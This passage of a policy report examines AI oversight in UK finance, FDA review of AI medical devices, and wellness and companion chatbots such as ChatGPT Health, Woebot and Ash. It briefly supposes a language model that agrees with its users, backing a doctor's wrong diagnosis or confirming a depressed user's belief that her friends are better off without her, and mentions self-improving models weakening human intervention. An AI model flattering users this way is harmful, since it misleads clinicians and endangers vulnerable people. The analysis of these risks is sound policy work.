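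The Bank may also examine AI in a different exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows an economic shock through markets and firms. According to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, officials were discussing AI as one option for the next round but had not made a decision. One of their worries is that AI trading agents could all respond to a fall in prices the same way and deepen it. The current round, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027.

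In all of these exercises, the Bank tests how firms would cope, but nobody tests the model. Even if the sector passed them all, the results would not show whether a developer's safeguards work.

### What firms know about the AI they buy

The best evidence on how British finance uses AI comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run four times. The latest edition is the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The regulators cautioned that the results describe only the firms that took part, and that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality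 systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly material | – | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material systems that come from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |

"Highly material" is the firms' own rating of importance. The number of highly material systems rose while their share of the total fell, so the number of systems in the survey must have more than doubled. In 2024 firms used outside suppliers for their most important systems about as often as for the rest. By 2026 they were much more likely to use outside suppliers for the important ones.

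British financial firms depend on outside suppliers for just over half of their most important AI systems. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Firms were judging their own knowledge, and some probably overrated it, but the gap between 24% and 77% is hard to attribute to the wording of a question.

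Rules that cover more kinds of AI have not solved this. The British regulators' 2023 principles on model risk are technology-neutral. FIN, a news service on financial regulation, reports that the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI, whereas their American counterparts left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. But 54% of respondents said that applying such principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty. Some firms also neglect checks that need no help from a vendor. DIGIT reports that 94% of those that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half did continuous monitoring and about half did periodic reviews.

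So far, firms have given AI agents little freedom. Of those that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions by staff, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as starting payments or executing trades. Respondents worried more about attacks from outside, with 57% rating the risk of AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe and 80% expecting it to be so within one to three years.

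### Critical third parties

Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. If one of them failed, many banks could lose services at the same time, and no single bank could prevent it. Parliament gave regulators powers over such suppliers in 2023 through the critical third parties regime.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' advice and after consulting the company. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the criteria include whether disruption at the supplier could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The law does not limit how many suppliers the Treasury may designate, and they need not be British.

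A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. It must also test its resilience and assess itself regularly, as Tech Monitor reported, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The Bank, the FCA and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, share oversight of these suppliers. They can demand information from them, and make and enforce rules for them. This gives them much more control over technology companies than American bank regulators get from guidance addressed to banks.

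The Treasury was slow to use the regime. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for another 18 months. In early 2026, the Treasury Committee's report on AI in finance urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers on which the sector depends. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* quoted a critic's complaint that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". The first designations, in July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

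OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud providers. It has followed the committee's advice on cloud companies but not, so far, on companies that mainly develop AI. There is a case for waiting to designate these companies, because a bank that uses a model for drafting and coding can manage for a day without it, but not without its payment systems. That case weakens as firms put bought-in AI into their most important systems.

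Designating an AI developer would still give regulators only limited power over it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the regulators' oversight as limited to the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms. Regulators could ask OpenAI how it would keep serving banks during an outage or after an attack on its systems. The regime gives them no mandate to ask how OpenAI trained the model, or whether the model would help a criminal break into a bank.

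### Power over banks and power over models

If an American company were about to release a model that could find and exploit flaws in payment software, the PRA and the FCA could press banks to repair their systems, isolate the most sensitive ones and practise recovering from an attack. These measures would work just as well against an open-weight model from China or a stolen copy, which a British licensing law could not keep out of criminals' hands. Banks would therefore need strong defences even if Britain had the frontier law that Labour promised.

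But the regulators could not make the company run a test, add a safeguard or postpone the release. AISI might have found the danger if the company had let it examine the model, but it could not stop the release either. Designating the company as a critical third party would not have helped much, because that regime covers disruption to the services banks use, and a model can help attackers while still working normally for banks. The regime could even discourage the company from withdrawing a model at once after finding a dangerous fault. Withdrawal may be the safest response, but it would cause the kind of disruption to banks that regulators want suppliers to avoid.

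Bailey has asked for testing as well as resilience. In July he wrote, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider deployment. In September he published an article on models that help to improve themselves, a process he feared could weaken society's ability to intervene. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that he called rigorous testing before and after deployment "a sensible starting point". He thought a more formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was not the right place to start.

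Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was asking for tests that he has no power to order. Testing first and legislating later has some merit, because a law written before anyone knows which tests work could commit developers to the wrong ones. But the tests would be voluntary, unlike those the Bank's supervisors require of banks, so companies could refuse them, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

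### How well the sector-led approach has worked

Financial regulators know which services must be running again within hours, which suppliers many banks share, and what a bank can realistically repair in a week. A new AI regulator would take years to learn this. Financial regulators can also fit their demands to how AI is used, so that a payment system gets closer attention than a tool for drafting emails. They can turn to AISI for knowledge of the models, as Bailey told the committee they do.

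Supporters also claim that existing regulators can act faster than Parliament can pass a law, but the record is mixed. The authorities issued the May statement soon after Mythos had demonstrated its abilities, because it reinforced existing rules. They have also been fairly quick to offer examples and advice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), for instance, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its live tests of AI. But when the authorities needed new powers over suppliers, about three years passed between the 2023 Act and the first designation.

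General-purpose models fit badly into this system because their uses cross the boundaries between regulators. Many people now ask chatbots about money, and a chatbot can influence a pension decision even if its developer is not a financial firm. The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) reports that a July review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, recommended that the regulator examine whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need to come under financial regulation. Even if the FCA extended its rules, its concern would be what chatbots tell people about money. Another body would be responsible for the same model's advice on medicines, and no regulator would be responsible for its behaviour inside the company that trained it. Adding more sector regulators would not close that gap, since each would examine only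 the model's uses in its own sector.

The government has begun to move beyond the sector-led approach through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering how the bill could address the risk of losing control of AI as well as cyber attacks. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

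Smith (2026) read the amendment much more broadly in a critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She wrote that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refused. She objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause and that developers could withhold the foreign models Britain depends on. She cited research that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no frontier AI law to cause those delays, so the figures are weak evidence of what this clause would do.

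If Smith is right about the clause's scope, it would give the state the power over developers that financial regulators lack. Whether it covered a developer would still depend on the developer's customers. In her example, the bill covers an AI company as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre uses its model. A developer with no such customers in Britain might not be covered, however dangerous its model.

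## AI medical devices reviewed by the FDA

A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease usually has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, and the agency can refuse. Financial regulators lack this power over AI models. If demand for testing comes from legal powers, AI medical devices should be among the best-tested AI products on sale.

### A scan reader on its way to market

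A company that builds software to mark possible signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays for radiologists must first state the software's intended use, meaning what it is for, which patients it is for and who will act on the result. If the company says the tool helps radiologists examine adults who already have worrying symptoms, the FDA will judge it for that purpose only. The company would normally need a new review to sell it later for screening healthy people.

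A device's intended use largely determines its risk class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, most of which need no premarket review, meaning a regulator's check of the evidence before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most scan-reading software. Class III covers devices whose failure would be most dangerous, such as pacemakers. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reported that the FDA has moved some scan-reading software from class III to class II with "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device.

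A class II product usually reaches the market through the 510(k) route. The company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. For the X-ray tool, the company might run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with the predicate's. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients and follow what happens to them. Nearly all AI devices have come through this route. Because each cleared product can serve as a predicate for the next, a new device may be several comparisons away from any product that went through a clinical trial.

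If the X-ray tool had no suitable predicate but posed only a low or moderate risk, the company could make a De Novo request and show that the tool's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA would then create a new type of device with its own controls, and competitors could use the tool as their predicate. A class III product generally needs premarket approval, and the company must prove that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

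Companies update software more often than physical devices such as pacemakers, and a significant change normally requires another submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a company agree with the FDA in advance on certain updates and the tests each must pass. The maker of the X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release an update only if the tool still performs as well on a fixed set of scans. The maker could not use the plan to add tuberculosis detection, because that would change the tool's intended use.

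### False alarms when a disease is rare

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose the X-ray tool scores 95% on both, and two clinics each use it on 20,000 people.

| | Screening healthy adults | Patients with worrying symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| People who have lung cancer | 100 (0.5%) | 4,000 (20%) |
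| Cancers flagged | 95 | 3,800 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 200 |
| False alarms | 995 | 800 |
| Chance that a flagged person has cancer | 8.7% | 82.6% |

In the screening clinic, the tool wrongly flags 5% of the 19,900 people without cancer. That makes 995 false alarms against 95 correct ones, so a flagged person has about a one in 11 chance of having cancer. Those wrongly flagged may go through unnecessary scans or a biopsy. The specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for half of the flags to be right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since software that never flagged anyone would be right 99.5% of the time.

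The two clinics use the same software and differ only in their patients. The FDA therefore has good reason to tie its review of a narrow tool like this one to an intended use. If a company tested the tool on an archive in which half the scans showed cancer, 95% of the flags would be correct, but that figure would be useless to the screening clinic.

### 1,614 devices and a disputed language model

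The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). A year earlier it had 1,451 (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*).

Sources disagree on whether any of these devices uses a large language model. In June the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But in September a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI.

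UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for changing them. The patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the software uses the clinician's rules to calculate the next instruction. In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Both accounts could therefore be true if the health department counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function itself.

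The FDA's evidence for UpDoc consisted mainly of software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The "Clinical Studies" section of the summary reads "Not applicable", although a Stanford randomised trial had studied a related voice system, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, thinks the main danger is that the language model will pass the wrong facts to the algorithm. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the model records 150, the algorithm may calculate the wrong dose even though it is working correctly.

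UpDoc also has a change control plan. The company may add new insulins, languages and ways of entering data if each update passes all of its automated tests and leaves the fixed dosing logic intact. The changes the FDA lists do not include replacing the language model. The public record does not name the model, so an outsider can't tell whether the company has replaced it.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

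Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting each pairing of a device with a recall number. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

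The study can't show that better trials would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some devices they counted as unvalidated may have had unpublished tests. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest this might reflect rushed launches, but it might also reflect wider use and closer monitoring. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

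A newer study weakens, but doesn't remove, the link between missing evidence and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. Only 505 had a publicly reported clinical performance study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
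|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

These raw differences are large, but they shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other device features. Devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Hardware mattered more, with companies recalling 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. A scanner, for example, can have an electrical fault unrelated to its AI.

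Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports that people had not used the product as its maker expected. A test on archived scans would miss many such problems, because nobody has to act on the result. The recall statistics alone therefore understate the case for better evidence before sale, which should include observations of clinicians using the software as well as measurements of its accuracy.

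### Software for clinicians that escapes review

Congress took some software for clinicians out of the FDA's hands in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) sets out the four conditions that such clinical decision support software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
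- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The X-ray tool analyses images, so it can't qualify. Whether other software qualifies depends largely on how the FDA reads the conditions. In 2022 the agency read them narrowly, treating a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease.

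The FDA relaxed this reading on 6 January 2026. It still regards software that makes a single recommendation as a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The FDA can withdraw this policy, known as enforcement discretion, without a change in the law. National Law Review and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) report the agency's examples of what the policy does and does not cover.

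| Software for a clinician | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific approved antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | No |
| Estimates longer-term risks after a lung transplant | No |
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Yes |
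| Makes the same prediction using genetic data whose relevance is not established | Yes |

A doctor who must act within 24 hours has less time to question a prediction. The FDA considers time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. But it now accepts a summary of the software's general approach, whereas it used to recommend more detailed disclosure.

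Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He didn't want the agency to hold back tools that doctors find useful. The complaint behind this was reasonable. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, was among those who had warned that the 2022 policy could lead developers to limit their products' functions to avoid costly regulation. Patients gain nothing when a developer makes a program list three options without identifying the best one, just to avoid FDA oversight.

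Gonzalez and Newberger agreed that the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but asked whether it had now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Gonzalez and Newberger also found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

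Covington is right about how much of the old policy survives, but the new exception has a serious weakness. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice, the developer decides this before launch, and it is often the question the doctor wants help with. If the software is wrong about the antibiotic, its developer may also be wrong that it qualifies for the exception.

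Language models could benefit considerably from the FDA's updated guidance. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said in an interview for Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that two of its examples reverse the 2022 policy. A model that analysed only a radiologist's written findings, not the scan, might avoid the condition on images. On the same day, the FDA widened its separate exemption for general wellness products.

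### What hospitals check for themselves

Even a well-tested tool can fail at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the tests. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

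In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* on how many American hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy and bias. They used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reported in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% of these hospitals used predictive models. Among those that did, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had checked for bias.

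Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had built their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had higher profit margins. Rural hospitals, small remote ones and those serving deprived areas ran them less often. Nong pointed out that these hospitals often buy models designed for very different patients. That gives them more reason to check than a teaching hospital that trained a model on its own records.

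In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, government researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the next round of the same survey and found some improvement.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked accuracy for at least some models | 80% | 82% |
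| Checked bias for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Checked bias for at least some models | 73% | 74% |

The figures in the *Health Affairs* study are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models", so it probably did not count hospitals that had checked only a few. Most hospitals evidently do some testing. But only about half of the hospitals invited to the 2024 survey responded, and they reported their own practices, so a "check" could be anything from a careful study to a brief, informal review. Among respondents with models, 21% did not know whether they had checked for bias.

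Many of these models predict missed appointments or simplify billing and would not need FDA review anyway. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), Nong and colleagues described models that hospitals build for themselves as outside federal regulation and suggested that policymakers look at them again.

### Why intended use fits a general-purpose model badly

The FDA strictly controls which AI medical devices can be sold, but it is often lenient about the evidence it requires. It can keep the X-ray tool off the market, which no bank examiner can do to a loan model, and it can hold the company to the exact changes they agreed on. Yet the tool could reach hospitals without a prospective study, and a hospital that buys it may never test it on local patients. Medical AI still faces firmer demands than most AI products, but only when the FDA regulates it.

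A general-purpose model has no single intended use. One hospital might use the same language model to write up consultations, suggest antibiotics, answer staff questions and talk to patients through a cleared insulin app, and the FDA might review only the app. If the model tends to agree with its users, a doctor who asks it to justify a suspected diagnosis will get plausible reasons for it even if the diagnosis is wrong. This undermines the condition that a clinician must be able to review a recommendation independently, because the model's explanation favours the doctor's view just as its recommendation does.

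The FDA acknowledged some of these difficulties in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper asking for comments on generative AI devices. The paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Testers would examine the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, not just the underlying model. They might check whether the product recognises emergencies, resists attempts to push it outside its purpose and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. Clinicians might then judge its work on real cases, or the company might run it silently alongside normal care.

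These would be much better tests for a language model than a comparison with an old dose calculator. But the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. MedTech Dive reports that the agency already has a pilot programme that exempts some digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from patients. Innolitics supports this approach because a study before launch tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch later changes. That is a fair point about rented models, which a developer may update without the device company asking. But the approach also makes patients' safety depend on monitoring, which Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive is still looser than it should be.

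Groups representing hospitals and doctors have urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But a device company that rents its model from a developer usually knows no more than a bank does about how the developer trained and tested it.

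To fill that gap, the FDA has suggested a "foundation model device master file". A model developer could give the agency confidential details of its training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates, and device companies could refer to the file in their applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove its product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA has asked what would make the file useful when developers have little incentive to disclose. The agency could create one by refusing to clear devices built on undocumented models, but a developer with plenty of other customers might then give up the medical device market rather than file.

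## Health and companion chatbots sold to the public

A company can also avoid FDA review by describing its chatbot as a "wellness" product. The agency regulates software according to its intended use, and a chatbot offered for wellness usually needs no review, even though some of the people who confide in it are ill. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or conversation, have no sector regulator.

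### What a company may claim without review

The 2016 law that exempted some software for clinicians also excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's current guidance on this exclusion, *General Wellness* (2026), also covers products other than software. Under it, the FDA does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product intended only for general wellness is a device or meets the rules for devices.

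A few words in an advertisement can therefore determine whether anyone reviews a product. Without review, a company may say its app helps people manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may mention a disease only indirectly, as in the FDA's example of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The FDA warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

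The test for low risk suits physical products better than conversation. A product fails if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot, and a company could easily conclude that software that only produces words is low risk. But the FDA also recommends asking whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate apps that treat depression. On that basis, it could regulate a wellness chatbot that works much like those apps.

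The revision of 6 January 2026 was mainly about wearable sensors. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that it followed a dispute with the wearable maker Whoop. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, and Whoop replied that the feature was for wellness. The new guidance lets companies estimate blood pressure with non-invasive sensors if the results are solely for wellness, and includes an example much like Whoop's product. Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the agency should "let the market decide" on products that do not claim to be medical grade.

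The FDA's revision changed little on paper for chatbots. It lets a wellness product tell a user that seeing a professional might help, provided the product does not name a disease or call the user's results abnormal. The FDA wrote this condition with sensors in mind, but it would give a chatbot company that followed it a reason not to mention depression to a user who showed every sign of it.

### Two apps built on the same model

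Suppose two start-ups rent the same language model and give it nearly the same instructions. One sells its app "to treat major depression in adults" and the other "to help you feel calmer and more connected". A woman who has slept badly for weeks and stopped seeing her friends could open either app and describe her days. In both, the model would use a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy to help her question the thought that nobody wants to spend time with her.

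| | Sold to treat depression | Sold to support wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Medical device | Probably a general wellness product |
| Evidence before sale | FDA review, probably with a controlled clinical trial | None that the FDA requires |
| Replacing the model | New submission, unless an agreed plan covers the change | The company decides |
| Serious harm to a user | The company must report it to the FDA | No duty to report it to the FDA |

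The trial is probable because the FDA already requires one for similar products. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the existing rules for digital therapies without AI require well-controlled clinical trials, software validation and a hazard analysis.

If the model tends to agree with its user, it may confirm the woman's belief that her friends are better off without her. The FDA could ask the company selling the depression app how often this happens, and block the app's sale if it happens too often. The wellbeing company might well run the same test, but nobody outside the company would require it or see the result.

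Treating the two apps differently makes some sense, because someone with severe depression is more likely to rely on an app sold as a treatment and may therefore put off seeing a doctor. But the distinction assumes that people choose the app whose label matches their condition. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users may shift quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

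### The argument over ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA relaxed its guidance, OpenAI announced a health section within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask the model to explain test results, prepare them for an appointment or compare insurance options. OpenAI began with a waiting list and a small group of early users. It said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

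OpenAI says its health service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is meant to support clinicians' care, not replace it. Over two years, more than 260 doctors gave feedback on the model's answers. OpenAI also scores the model on HealthBench, its own set of tests, using criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether an answer is safe and clear and whether it sends people to a clinician when it should. This is much more testing than many wellness companies do, but OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself.

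In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, student writers Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. The FDA may infer a product's intended use from any relevant source, including its design and what the company knows about how customers use it. A single function intended for diagnosis can bring a product under the agency's authority. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms, and ChatGPT Health can use their own records when it answers. Martin and Peile conclude that diagnosis is among the product's intended uses unless it has guardrails that stop people from seeking one.

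People ask ordinary chatbots about symptoms, and the developers know it. If that were enough to make a chatbot a medical device, every capable chatbot would be one, and the FDA would have to review models that people mostly use for other things. The case for treating a product as a medical device is stronger when a company names it "Health" and connects it to medical records.

Reason's opinion article *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* takes the opposite view of mental health chatbots. It argues that they offer coping skills without claiming to treat any condition, whereas the apps Rejoyn and DaylightRx are sold as treatments and rightly face regulation. It adds that registering a device costs $11,423 a year before any spending on evidence, and that higher prices would hurt people who can't find a therapist. The worry about access is serious. But as evidence that chatbots help, the article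 cites a trial of one called Therabot, which it credits with reducing depressive symptoms by 51%. If a chatbot does that, it is hard to argue that it isn't providing some form of treatment.

British regulators are less likely to accept this argument. ChatGPT Health would probably count as a medical device in the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026). OpenAI did not offer it in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area at launch, and confirmed that it was still working through additional compliance measures in the UK and the EU.

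### Happify, Woebot and Ash

A company can also use the wellness exemption as a way into the regulated market. *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2022, *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*) describes what it calls a regulatory switch. A company launches a wellness product without FDA review, collects data and customers, and later applies to sell a version of it as a device, and it can keep selling the wellness version throughout.

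Their main example was Happify, which sold a wellness app and ran a platform called Kopa. Kopa had no FDA clearance, and Happify used it to attract people with particular medical conditions and tell them about treatments. During the pandemic, the FDA relaxed its rules for digital devices that treat psychiatric disorders. Happify then drew on its existing users and data to launch Ensemble, a prescription app for major depression and generalised anxiety. It also got FDA permission to study Kopa as a treatment for both conditions.

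Simon and colleagues thought that starting in the wellness market could improve products and help companies find out whether a review would be worth the expense, though at some risk to users' safety and to competition. They did not accuse Happify of anything dishonest, since it was moving towards regulation. The arrangement is weak because nothing obliges a company to make that move. If the wellness product sells well, the company can keep collecting data from people with medical conditions indefinitely, without the protections those people would have in a clinical trial.

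Woebot Health tried to move from consumer chatbots to FDA-regulated products but gave up. It launched a therapy chatbot in 2017 and in 2021 won a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA for a separate product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In a notice reproduced in DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*, the company said the FDA had not evaluated its products for adults, adolescents or maternal health. Woebot Health closed the app on 30 June 2025.

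In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed its closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Adding it created another problem because the FDA had not explained how to test products based on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to build a new product that would avoid FDA regulation. Her account may leave out a commercial reason. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure partly to a broader preference for generative systems over scripted ones like Woebot.

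Britain shows what happens when a regulator closes the wellness route. The American company Slingshot AI calls its model the first "foundation model for psychology" but presents Ash, the chatbot built on it, as a "consumer wellbeing app". That description has kept Ash on sale in the United States, but the UK leaves little room for such claims, as Aguilar (2026) explained in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT*. Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026. It had spent months talking to regulators before that, according to slides by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health.

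*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports where former British users went for support after Ash was withdrawn. The most common main source was a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, at 27%, while 26% had no support. Another 8% relied mainly on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service. Of those who used general-purpose AI for mental health, 78% cited instant access as a reason and 74% cited cost, but only 19% found it more helpful than the alternatives.

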